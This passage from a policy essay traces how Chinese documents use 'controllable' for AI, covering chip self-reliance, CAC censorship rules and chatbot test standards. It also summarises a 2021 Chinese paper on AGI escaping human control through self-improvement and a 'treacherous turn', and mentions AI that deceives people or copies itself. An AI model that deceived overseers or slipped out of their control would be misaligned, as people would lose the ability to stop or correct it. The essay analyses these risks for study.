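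The 2018 readout supports the reading fairly well. National security appears in the same sentence as the formula, and core technologies appear in the same speech. But Xi also mentioned the interests of the people, then turned directly to law and ethics. The 2017 plan fits less well. In two of its three passages, the State Council was worried about jobs, ethics and privacy, which would be at risk even if all the chips and code were Chinese. If this is sovereign control, it is the domestic kind, in which the state supervises AI's effects on society.

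The contrast with technical safety also needs a qualification, because the plan asks for tests of risk and explainability and for tools to assess how safe algorithms are. Apart from the remark about robot alienation, it does not address the catastrophic risks that Sheehan's article is about. But Sheehan's claim was about the statements of senior Party leaders, and the plan is a State Council document. The reading holds for the leaders but would mislead if applied to everything the government published about "controllable" AI in those years.

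The government's next steps give the reading some further support, because officials spent money on Chinese AI long before they did much to supervise it. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes the years from 2017 to early 2020 as a time of heavy investment and minimal regulation. Chinese companies' share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, ahead of the American share of 38%. The Ministry of Science and Technology was in charge, and the internet regulator, the CAC, had only a marginal role.

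The State Council had set a slow timetable. By 2020 it expected only initial ethical norms and regulations in some areas, and by 2025 it planned for China to be able to assess and control the safety of AI (安全评估和管控能力). Officials following the plan would not be expected to have binding rules in 2018, so the lack of them does not show that the passages on risk were empty.

### What control of each layer requires

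The AI stack consists of the layers that AI depends on, from chips and basic software to models and applications. Foreign companies and governments can interfere with each layer in a different way, so a country that wants independent control needs different measures for each.

Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train a model, and more to run it for users. Chips that a Chinese company already owns keep working after a foreign government bans further sales, so stockpiling helps until the chips become outdated or too few. To replace them, China needs its own designs, factories that can make them, and the equipment for those factories. The State Council's link between AI and the older programme for chip-making equipment reflects this need. A Chinese company that designs an excellent processor but has it made abroad still depends on foreign manufacturers.

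A framework is software that developers use to build and train models. Many frameworks are open source, so their foreign authors cannot take back the copies that Chinese developers have. But programmers adapt frameworks closely to particular chips, and code written for one maker's processors may run slowly on another's, or not at all. A country that changes its chips must therefore also change much of its software and persuade developers to learn the new software. This gave the State Council a reason to want hardware, software and cloud services that fit together, and it explains why officials who discuss 自主可控 so often talk about an "ecosystem".

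Control over a model depends largely on whether its developer releases the weights, the numbers the model learns in training. If a company can use a foreign model only over the internet, the supplier can refuse service at any time and may see everything the company sends. A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can run it on its own computers, and nobody abroad can switch it off. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese developers have promoted open-weight models partly because cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify them. Inspecting a model gives less assurance than inspecting ordinary software, because even experts cannot tell from the weights how a model will behave.

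Open weights also show how control over supply can conflict with other kinds of control. The user gains independence because the developer gives up power over the model. If someone removes its safeguards, neither the developer nor a regulator can recall the copies. An open-weight model is about as controllable as foreign technology can be by the standards of the banking rules, but much less so if control means being able to stop a dangerous system.

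Chinese leaders have treated data as a strength. In the 2018 session Xi spoke of China's advantage in "vast quantities of data", and foreign governments cannot easily cut China off from records of its own citizens and companies. But Xi had asked for 自主可控 in the data layer as early as 2017, because Chinese companies also need technology to collect, store, clean and analyse the data. China's five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 listed this technology among the areas where the country needed breakthroughs. Xi also wanted China to protect its most important data, so the fear of foreign spying applied to this layer as well as the fear of dependence.

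### Supply cut-offs and the US export controls

By 2020 Xi was speaking openly about the danger that foreigners would stop selling to China. On 10 April 2020 he told the Party's commission on economic affairs that, in areas that mattered to national security, China had to build a domestic supply system that was "independent and controllable, safe and reliable" (自主可控、安全可靠), so that the economy could keep running in extreme conditions. He also wanted other countries' industries to depend more on China, to deter them from deliberately cutting off supplies. The speech appears in a collection of his remarks on science published by the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

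This phrase contains all three adjectives of the AI formula, 安全, 可靠 and 可控, but Xi was talking about uninterrupted supplies. Readers therefore cannot tell from the formula alone whether a speaker is thinking of machines or supplies. The addition of 自主 is a better sign of which is meant. In the same year Xi used 自主可控 for high-end medical equipment, quantum technology and the industries of the Yangtze region, each time discussing gaps in China's technology or the security of its supply chains. But in September 2020 he also told scientists that the more other countries tried to shut China out, the less it should shut itself in.

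In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the advanced graphics processors used to train large models. According to Singer and Sheehan, the controls looked at the time like a major and perhaps existential threat to Chinese AI. Their effect turned out to be modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and the American chip designer Nvidia created new ones that complied with the rules. Chinese leaders could not have known this in 2022, and self-reliance is partly insurance against stricter rules later.

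The US export controls also gave the policy a justification it had lacked in 2014, when Chinese regulators had little evidence that anyone planned to cut off supplies. Nvidia wanted to sell to China, but the US government restricted its sales.

China's leaders had more reason to want control over the supply of AI technology, but they became less strict with the companies that developed it. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had shown them that China was behind, and the economy was weak. Singer and Sheehan argue that the leadership was willing to give up some control to catch up. They see a recurring pattern in which the Party promotes growth when it feels technologically vulnerable and reasserts ideological control when it feels strong. If they are right, one kind of control tends to tighten as the other loosens, because a threat to the supply of chips makes self-reliance more urgent and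 strict supervision of Chinese developers harder to justify.

### The phrases in 2025 and 2026

Recent documents use the two phrases for fairly distinct purposes. Xi made the call for 自主可控 hardware and software mentioned earlier at a Politburo session in April 2025, just after urging work on high-end chips and basic software. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* identifies the session as the Politburo's first on AI since 2018. The call addressed the danger of dependence, as with big data in 2017.

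Four months later the State Council used 安全可控 ("safe and controllable") in its "AI Plus" opinions on spreading AI through the economy. It aimed for intelligent devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The phrase comes last in a list of general requirements, directly after "open and shared" (开放共享), and the State Council does not say there who should control what. Because the opinions cover the use of AI in industry, consumption and public services, the phrase most resembles the 2017 plan's reference to "applications". The requirement of openness makes it unlikely that the drafters meant only Chinese technology, although they may also have wanted protection from foreign interference.

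In March 2026, the government published the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy until 2030. DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that it is the first such plan since the export controls and since today's kind of AI became popular, but that China's high-tech ambitions go back decades. Self-reliance was thus an old aim that had become more urgent. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese business magazine, found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" at a time when Chinese developers had produced seven of the world's 28 highest-ranked language models.

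Chinese companies could compete with the best in the world in models, at the top of the stack, while still depending on others for lower layers such as chips. A Chinese model's high rank does not show whose chips its developer trained it on, and Xi had told the Politburo the year before that China still had weaknesses in core AI technologies.

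## Control of what AI systems say

A chatbot that a Chinese company trains on Chinese chips can still give answers that the Party does not want the public to read. Officials therefore also want control over what AI systems produce and over the companies that offer them. They are concerned about content that they regard as a threat to Party rule or social stability. The internet regulator, the CAC, writes the rules, and the companies carry them out.

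Xi has described this aim without the word 可控. According to Wan Xinrong (2024), in *用主流价值导向驾驭算法的内在动因、本质透视与实践路径*, he has called for "mainstream values" to steer (驾驭) algorithms so that the authorities get better at guiding public opinion. In a remark quoted by Jiang Junming (2024), in *推荐算法影响下主流意识形态传播的挑战及应对策略*, Xi gives Party committees at every level the task of controlling (掌控) the dominant position in online ideology, which he says means protecting the country's sovereignty and political power. Who is in control is much clearer here than in the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable".

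### Rules for algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots

The CAC began with recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose which posts, videos and news a user sees. Sheehan told Colville that officials saw these algorithms as a threat to their power to set the news agenda. The South China Morning Post's *China’s internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote ‘mainstream values’* describes an earlier draft in which the CAC wanted platforms to direct users to material on Xi Jinping Thought and China's economic progress, and away from celebrity gossip and extravagant lifestyles. Nine agencies then published joint objectives that stressed businesses' responsibility and the party-state's priorities, according to DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021).

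The binding rules on algorithmic recommendation took effect on 1 March 2022. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) notes that the final version gave other agencies a share in enforcing them. In the first article's list of purposes, promoting "core socialist values" (社会主义核心价值观), the Party's official list of public values, comes before national security and the rights of citizens. The term 可控 came up in discussion of the rules, when Zheng Hao, quoted in China Electronics News (2022), wanted algorithms to have the correct orientation and their development to be 安全可控、自主创新 ("safe and controllable, independently innovative"). As in the 2017 plan, "controllable" describes the development of a technology, and "independently innovative" adds the older goal of self-reliance.

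The next rules, which took effect on 10 January 2023, covered "deep synthesis" (深度合成), the regulators' term for AI that generates or alters text, images, sound or video, including deepfakes. The rules use 可控 once, in Article 7, which requires providers to have "safe and controllable technical safeguards" (安全可控的技术保障措施). The phrase comes at the end of a list of duties that includes registering users, reviewing algorithms and published information, and preparing for emergencies.

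The CAC did not define these safeguards, but the neighbouring articles suggest their purpose. Providers must verify users' real identities, check what users enter and what the system produces, and report illegal or "unhealthy" content to the authorities. If regulators find a serious risk, they can tell a company to stop registering users or updating information. The state thus controls companies, which in turn control their users and their systems' output. Article 7 does not require companies to avoid foreign software, though a cautious company might do so because of how banks had understood 安全可控.

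The CAC issued these rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and soon had to write new ones. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, do not contain the word 可控. They require providers and users to uphold core socialist values, and ban content that incites people to subvert state power, harms the national image or undermines national unity. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem by retraining the model or similar means, and report to the authorities. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how workers labelled it.

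A different article addresses suppliers by encouraging the use of "secure and trustworthy" (安全可信) chips, software and data. Legislators had chosen the same phrase for the Cybersecurity Law. So in 2023 the CAC covered both political content and dependence on suppliers without calling anything "controllable".

The measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. A company or laboratory that develops a powerful model for its own use is exempt, even if the model is dangerous in other ways. This limit fits a concern about public opinion better than a concern that people could lose control of a machine. Sheehan also said that the CAC had weakened its draft considerably after other parts of the government objected to sacrificing the AI industry to censorship.

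### The test for a chatbot

Companies whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC. TC260's standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), sets out how to test such a service and has been in force since 1 November 2025. Its Chinese text uses 安全 throughout but never 可控.

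*Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), in CSET's English translation, lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern core socialist values and range from inciting subversion to pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of personal rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

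A company that wants to launch a text-only chatbot first takes a random sample from each source of training data, such as a website. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or unhealthy, the company may not collect data from that source. After collecting the data, it samples again with the same limit, then filters all the data before training. The company may use data from abroad if it combines them "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard sets no proportion.

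The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates every week. The list must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political risks and 100 for each form of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the company decides what most of the list covers. It also writes three banks of test questions and updates them every month. Assessors then take samples and apply the following pass marks.

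| What assessors check | Size of question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | None | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, with software | None | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand | 2,000 | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, with software | The same 2,000 | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
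| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering, so it is less lenient than it may look. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass, but the finished service must also screen what users type, and the company must suspend people who repeatedly enter banned content.

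The last two tests work against each other. A chatbot that refused every political question would do well on the first but fail the second, because the questions it should not refuse cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The chatbot has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way. *Guided Intelligence* (Colville, Yang and colleagues), a report by the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, calls this "information guidance", meaning that the authorities shape what people read as well as withholding information.

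When the company files, it gives the CAC its labelling rules, keywords and test questions. CAC staff reportedly run extensive tests of their own. The CAC's exact criteria are not public, and companies keep their lists secret, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the official tests follow the standard. Supervision continues after a model passes. After talking to entrepreneurs in Shanghai in July 2024, Sheehan said that the CAC was constantly testing models and changed what counted as unacceptable from day to day or week to week.

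### What changed in 2025

TC260 published an earlier version in February 2024, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The pass marks in the table are the same in both. The new version has higher status because it is a national standard, though still a recommended one, and it describes in much more detail which records assessors should inspect and what they should find. Question banks must now cover every language and type of content that a service offers. Developers must check their models for back doors. Models that run on a user's own device must now contain a keyword filter and keep safety logs.

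TC260 also dropped several requirements:

- A company that builds on another firm's model no longer has to choose one that the other firm has filed with the authorities.
- Companies no longer have to assess whether their supplies of chips, software and computing power are stable.
- The advice to be careful with AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself is gone, as is the warning about malware and biological or chemical weapons.

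The 2024 version combined content control with the older fear of losing supplies and the newer fear of losing control of machines. The 2025 version mostly covers content. TC260 still addresses loss of control of machines in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, also from 2025.

### "Controllability" of generated content

Framework 2.0 also applies 可控 to what a model produces. Its passage on guardrails (安全护栏), which Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) quotes in Chinese and English, covers measures that recognise and block unwanted inputs and outputs. Developers can use fixed rules for this, or a second model trained to spot bad content. The guardrails also protect against data leaks and prompt attacks, in which someone words a request to get around a model's restrictions. They are meant to ensure the "controllability, compliance, and safety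 of generated content" (生成内容的可控性、合规性和安全性).

Whoever operates the guardrails, usually the company, has immediate control over what the system says. TC260 does not specify who decides which outputs are unwanted, but it puts "compliance" directly after "controllability", and for a public chatbot in China compliance includes the CAC's rules on political content. An engineer could use the same filter to block criticism of the Party or instructions for making a weapon. The Tsinghua glossary, by the Chinese legal scholar Li Qiang, lists guardrails among the measures against loss of control of AI, so he sees them as useful for more than censorship.

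### Information control and catastrophic risk

In July 2025 Colville argued for the China Media Project that Western researchers were too quick to assume that China shared their idea of AI safety. He mentioned Sheehan, who had told him the year before that Chinese views were changing, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, who had written that China cared about the same risks. Another supposed sign of agreement was a safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Colville pointed out that ten of them had also helped write the TC260 standard. He concluded that they probably understood "AI safety" in the pledge as a Party-led project that put political security first.

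His best evidence is a set of sample test questions that one of the main bodies behind the standard helped write. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and democratisation in Taiwan as harmful to national unity. According to Colville and colleagues, the only question about biological weapons asks how to accuse a country of developing them without evidence. A company could pass such a test without finding out whether its chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* similarly notes that a draft standard on training data defines safety to include both protection from physical harm and censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule.

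Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The DeepSeek and Zhipu chatbots recommended none and praised the government's work on minority cultures, while Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some but added official language about national unity. This sample was small, but the later report covered models from ten companies, including foreign firms building on Chinese models, and found none completely free of official guidance. Developers who adapted Chinese models struggled to remove it. In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) likewise warns that these controls can survive when a local developer adapts a model. Some of the Chinese state's control over content therefore remains in open-weight models used abroad, even though the state cannot recall them.

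The inference from the pledge is weaker. A company can help write a censorship standard because it needs the CAC's approval, and still worry about other dangers. Two scientists who contributed to the standard also wrote a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. Colville takes this as further evidence that the standard reflects the main Chinese idea of safety, but it equally suggests that the same people can care about both censorship and other dangers.

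That is close to Sheehan's view. In his account, AI regulation from 2021 to mid-2023 was mainly about managing public opinion, and the leadership left it to the CAC. Then leading Chinese scientists began to speak publicly about catastrophic risks, and the Politburo and Central Committee took a more direct interest in AI as a question of national power. Sheehan did not think the new concern had replaced censorship. He treated a deepfake as a compliance problem for the CAC and distinguished it from the danger of AI escaping human control.

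Colville's evidence does not refute this, because almost all of it comes from the system for approving public chatbots, where one would expect to find the CAC's older concerns. But it does show how unequal the two concerns were in that system. In 2024, a company had to test at least 1,000 answers for unacceptable content but only had to "pay close attention" to long-term risks such as AI that deceives people or copies itself. TC260 set no sample size or pass mark for those risks and removed them from the standard a year later.

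## Humans named as the controller, 2019–2023

While the CAC was writing its rules on content, another group of officials and scholars was working on AI ethics. The office that promotes the 2017 plan had set up an expert committee on AI governance, which advises the Ministry of Science and Technology. The committee published governance principles in June 2019 and ethical norms in September 2021. It called for controllable AI in both documents, but did not write that humans should be in control until 2021.

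### From the principles of 2019 to the norms of 2021

The fifth of the eight principles of 2019 is headed 安全可控, which DigiChina's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* translates as "secure/safe and controllable". Under this heading, the committee asked for AI systems to become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, so that people could gradually become able to audit, supervise, trace and trust them. It also wanted AI to withstand interference, and it repeated the 2017 plan's goal that China should be able to assess and control the safety of AI.

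"Controllable" here is a quality that engineers can improve, like transparency, whereas the State Council had mostly applied the word to the development of AI as a whole. The committee did not specify whether the company, a regulator or the user should do the auditing and supervising. It did not mention foreign suppliers in this passage, and another of its principles encourages international cooperation.

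The committee addressed advanced AI separately, in the last principle. It called for continued research on the potential risks of more advanced systems, so that AI would always develop in a direction that benefits humanity (人类). DigiChina translates 人类 as "society", which understates the concern. The committee was already considering future AI in 2019, but it asked only for research and forecasts and did not connect the subject with controllability.

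The *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) spell out the principles in more detail. They consist of six basic requirements and 18 more specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. One of the basic requirements is to ensure that AI is 可控可信, "controllable and trustworthy". The clause ends with a sentence that CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) translates as "Ensure that AI is always under human control." Before that, the committee gives people four powers:

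- to make decisions with full autonomy;
- to choose whether to accept a service that AI provides;
- to withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time;
- to halt an AI system at any time.

The Chinese word for autonomy in the first of these powers is 自主, which in the 2017 plan referred to machines or to China's self-reliance. In the 2021 clause, people have autonomy, and AI must not take it from them. CSET translates 中止 in the last power as "terminate", but the Chinese verb means to stop something in progress, perhaps only temporarily.

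The committee gave all four powers to 人类 (humanity), which avoided the problem that different people would use them. In a hospital that uses AI to read X-rays, for example, a patient could refuse and ask for a human doctor, but only the hospital or its supplier could halt the system. The power to decide might belong to the patient, the doctor or the hospital's management.

Under some of the later articles, suppliers should tell users when a product contains AI and give them a simple way to leave the AI mode. They should monitor their systems and be ready to help others intervene in them. Developers should improve 可控性 ("controllability") along with transparency and reliability, in a list that closely follows the one from 2019. The committee thus kept the engineering sense of the word and added a sense in which humans have authority over machines.

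Companies did not have to follow the norms. CSET points out that the committee did not specify how they would be enforced and did not mention penalties. The committee left agencies, companies and universities to write more specific rules if they wished.

The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* stressed users' rights and connected the norms with the government's campaign to rein in large technology companies. Readers at the time therefore did not necessarily see the norms as a warning about runaway machines. The article's reading fits the powers to refuse and withdraw well, but it fits the final sentence less well, because a shopper can decline to talk to a chatbot without anyone having to keep all AI under humanity's control. Sheehan is right to see a hint of something larger, though only in one sentence of a document about many subjects.

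### Gao Wen's paper on artificial general intelligence

Chinese scholars were discussing this larger danger before the committee wrote its norms. Wang Yanyu's 2020 article *人工智能风险研究*, from a history of science institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned that ethical constraints and self-regulation by companies would largely fail to contain the risks of future "strong AI" (强人工智能).

A better-known paper, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai, Duan Peiqi et al., 2021), discusses how people might lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and what could prevent it. It defines AGI as a single system that can deal with all kinds of intelligent tasks, unlike AI that needs a new system for each. The last of its seven authors is Gao Wen, who had given the lecture at the Politburo's 2018 session on AI.

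The argument starts from the point at which computers can design AI better than people can. Humans have good control over the first version of a system, but an AGI could write the rules for its own further development. Each improved version would be better at making the next, until the system was far beyond human understanding.

People can control an AI while it is weak, and need not fear it. Once it is stronger than they are, it may stop following orders, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the "treacherous turn" (背叛转折 in the paper). Liu and colleagues compare the relationship between people and AI to that between an employer and an agent with his own plans. They conclude that a system's good behaviour in early tests during development cannot be used to predict how it will behave later.

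If AI began explosive self-improvement, the default result would therefore be a catastrophe. Liu and colleagues want a "controlled" (受控制的) intelligence explosion rather than a ban. Scientists would prepare it by choosing the starting conditions so that the outcome stays within limits people can accept.

Liu and colleagues propose several safeguards. Programmers could write explicit rules that limit each action the system takes. Separate software could monitor its behaviour and interrupt it when it departs from what people expect. But humans cannot watch forever or foresee every situation, so the system should also have human values. They admit that this is hard, because a machine with the goal of keeping people smiling might simply stimulate their facial muscles. They also give a more ordinary example of lost control, an airliner that crashed because its automatic system was faulty and the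 crew could not switch to manual control.

The newsletter Logogram, in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, calls the paper meandering and confused in parts. For instance, Liu and colleagues seem to treat consciousness both as a human-like way of learning that researchers should aim for and as what makes AGI dangerous. The criticism is fair, and many of the main ideas come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The paper matters mostly because of Gao's position. According to Sheehan, Gao directed a major AI laboratory, was a dean at Peking University and sat on several high-level advisory bodies. In 2024 he was still the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI.

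The published summary of the 2018 session does not mention AI escaping control, so the paper does not show that the session discussed this risk. Gao did not become a campaigner on the issue. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, he described AGI as a distant possibility, while other prominent scientists called for research to shift rapidly towards safety.

The paper belongs to a research project of the Chinese Academy of Engineering whose title contains the phrase 自主可控, "independent and controllable". In another paper from the project, Zhu Shiqiang and Wang Yongheng (2021) discuss content security, which includes ensuring that information meets political requirements. In a third, Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao Wen (2021) recommend widening the supervision of AI in stages as the technology advances. Chinese researchers could evidently work on self-reliance, political content and the risk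 of AI escaping human control under one heading.

The committee may have taken its sentence on human control from Gao's paper, which appeared a few months earlier and also recommends that people be able to interrupt AI. But the paper does not include the powers to refuse or withdraw, and the committee had other possible sources. Diplomats at the United Nations, for example, had been debating human control of autonomous weapons for years. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022) describes a fairly stable group of officials, academics and companies who work out China's approach together, with the government in the lead. In such a group, an idea can enter policy without coming from any single paper.

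In October 2023 the committee's chair, Xue Lan, joined the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao in writing a paper that warned unchecked progress in AI could lead to human extinction. The paper is evidence of his views that year, but weaker evidence of what the committee meant in 2021.

### From an expert committee to Xi Jinping

China's diplomats adopted the wording within three months. It then appeared in increasingly authoritative documents, and Xi put it forward in October 2023. The table traces the wording from the 2019 principles onwards. Humans are the controllers in every row after the first, but responsibility for ensuring human control changes repeatedly.

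| Date | Document | Wording on control | Who must ensure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Governance principles | AI systems should become more controllable | Everyone involved in developing AI |
| September 2021 | Ethical norms | AI always under human control | Everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI |
| December 2021 | UN paper on military AI | "Relevant" weapons under human control | States |
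| November 2022 | UN paper on AI ethics | AI always under human control | Developers, at their governments' demand |
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun's speech | No risks beyond human control | The international community |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | AI always under human control | Developers |

On 13 December 2021 China submitted a paper on military AI to a conference in Geneva on the UN treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, told Xinhua (2021) that it was China's first proposal on regulating military uses of AI. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) asks countries to keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control and to make sure people can suspend them at any time. It also treats humans as finally responsible for what the weapons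 do. All three ideas are in the September norms.

The military paper also calls for AI that is more secure, reliable and "manageable", which is presumably another translation of 可控. This request comes directly before the sentence on human control, so the old formula and the new wording now appear together.

A second paper, on AI ethics in general, followed in November 2022. Most of it concerns civilian AI, but Xinhua (2022) reported that Li presented it at another meeting on the same weapons treaty. The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022), as reproduced in the AI policy database AGORA, asks governments to require developers to "ensure that AI is always under the control of humans". Immediately afterwards, it asks governments to require secure and controllable algorithms. It also opposes "exclusive groups" and the malicious obstruction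 of other countries' technology. The United States had restricted exports of AI chips to China the month before.

The foreign ministry submitted its ethics paper two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so by then references to humans losing control of AI had already spread beyond the science ministry and its advisers. This slightly corrects the account of Sheehan, who told Colville that only the science ministry had made such references before the rise of ChatGPT. ChatGPT's release therefore cannot be why Chinese officials began to use the wording, though the excitement about chatbots surely helps to explain why the subject reached the UN Security Council the next year.

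The UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one of the invited speakers, warned that AI might cause human extinction. Zhang Jun, China's UN ambassador, then set out five principles, one of them "safety and controllability". He said that the world must prevent risks "beyond human control", that machines must not kill autonomously, and that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments (Zhang, 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, as recorded by AGORA). He also compared AI to a wild horse that might run away.

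Zhang explained "controllability" in terms of human control. The earlier diplomatic papers had listed the two side by side, so a reader could take them as separate demands. In the same speech, Zhang accused "a certain developed country" of building exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' technology. The worry about foreign suppliers therefore remained, but he did not use "controllability" to describe it.

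Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The Chinese text repeats exactly the committee's 2021 wording that AI must 始终处于人类控制之下 ("always remain under human control"). Chinese officials treat set phrases carefully, so the repetition is almost certainly deliberate. But the initiative omits the four powers. Under the official English version, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), "R&D entities" must keep AI under human control and should also make it more explainable and predictable.

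Besides calling for developers to keep AI under human control, the Initiative covers older kinds of control, namely a state's access to foreign technology and its authority over imported AI. It opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, a clear reference to American export controls. It also says companies that sell AI abroad should respect the buyer country's sovereignty and obey its laws. The Chinese text adds that they should accept that country's jurisdiction, a demand missing from the English version.

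A few weeks later, China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, to the AI Safety Summit in Britain. According to Sheehan, China and 28 other parties, including the United States and the European Union, signed the Bletchley Declaration there. It concerns the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, and the need for countries to deal with them together. It places no new requirements on its signatories.

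In just over two years, the wording moved from an advisory committee's document to an initiative from Xi, the top leader. Its legal force barely changed, because Xi's Initiative was a proposal to other countries and gave Chinese ministries and companies no new legal duties.

### A principle without a test

Loss of control can mean that an operator cannot stop a particular machine, or that humanity as a whole no longer directs AI. From 2021 to 2023, Chinese officials wrote mostly about control in the second sense. They stated how people and AI ought to relate to each other, but did not say how anyone would notice that the relationship had gone wrong.

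They did not, for example, define the point at which control counts as lost. A bank might use AI to trade shares within thousandths of a second. A supervisor could switch the program off, but only after it had made thousands of trades that no person had approved. The committee's 2021 clause supports both the view that this program is under human control, because the switch works, and the view that it isn't, because the supervisor always acts too late.

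It is also difficult to design a test without a threshold. Assessors could check whether an operating system was "secure and controllable" against a national standard with eight indicators, but they had nothing comparable for human control. A test of human control would have to specify who must be able to stop the system, how quickly, and whether stopping it is enough if it has already copied itself to other computers. Zhang came closest to specifying this with his stop button, but he described it as an ability that "mankind" should have, which doesn't identify who would press the button.

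The foreign ministry made some progress by specifying who must ensure human control. In 2022 and 2023 it assigned the task to developers, while the committee had assigned it to everyone and added that humans are ultimately responsible. But a company that develops a model often does not run it. The Initiative also encourages developers to publish AI as open source, without explaining how they could guarantee that copies they cannot recall always remain under human control.

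Some vagueness was reasonable in 2021. International declarations are usually general because many governments have to agree to them, and no AI system could yet do what Gao and his colleagues feared. In 2024, Chinese drafters began to write definitions of loss of control and tests for it.

### Concern or diplomacy

Because the principle required so little of China, observers have disagreed about whether its officials meant it. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argued in *Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI* that China wanted to look like a responsible power. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called the military paper "gibberish". Ellis's master's thesis, *Silver Tongued* (2026), notes that researchers have found that China has called abroad for rules on autonomous weapons while developing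 them at home.

CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021) pointed out that China had also just accepted UNESCO guidelines that ban mass surveillance, though few people expected it to give up its own surveillance programme. According to Sheehan, China attended the Bletchley summit partly because its officials had repeatedly worried that other countries would shut them out of international AI governance, and signing helped secure them a place. China can also use the language of human control to criticize the United States, as defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin did in March 2026 when he condemned the American military's use of AI against Venezuela and Iran.

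The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns that AI could cause human extinction, takes the opposite view. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese leaders and scientists as evidence that China wants to cooperate. The statements are real, but MIRI chose them to support its case. It quotes Zhang on the runaway horse and the stop button but leaves out his attack on "a certain developed country", which would have helped readers see what else he wanted from the meeting.

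Diplomacy explains the later documents better than the earlier ones. Gao and his colleagues wrote in Chinese for Chinese engineers, and complained that China's own researchers and companies paid too little attention to the safety of AGI. The committee addressed its norms to people who work with AI in China. An official who only wanted to impress foreigners would have had little reason to start with a domestic audience. Logogram makes a similar point about Chinese scientists, who give most of their speeches in China, in Chinese, with no publicity abroad. It does say that some of them may talk about AI safety partly to join a global class of farsighted experts, but that is a personal motive rather than a diplomatic one.

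Some scientists and the officials they advised probably did hold this concern, and the foreign ministry then found it useful. It is much harder to tell whether Xi shared it in 2023. His endorsement shows that he saw no harm in the principle and some benefit in sponsoring it. A year later, Sheehan still could not say whether China had attended Bletchley out of genuine concern or as a geopolitical manoeuvre.

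The binding rules on Chinese companies show the government's priorities better than its speeches do. The CAC's measures on generative AI came into force a month after Zhang asked for a stop button. A laboratory that built a powerful system for its own use still did not have to show the CAC that anyone could switch it off.

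## Loss of control as a named danger, 2024–2026

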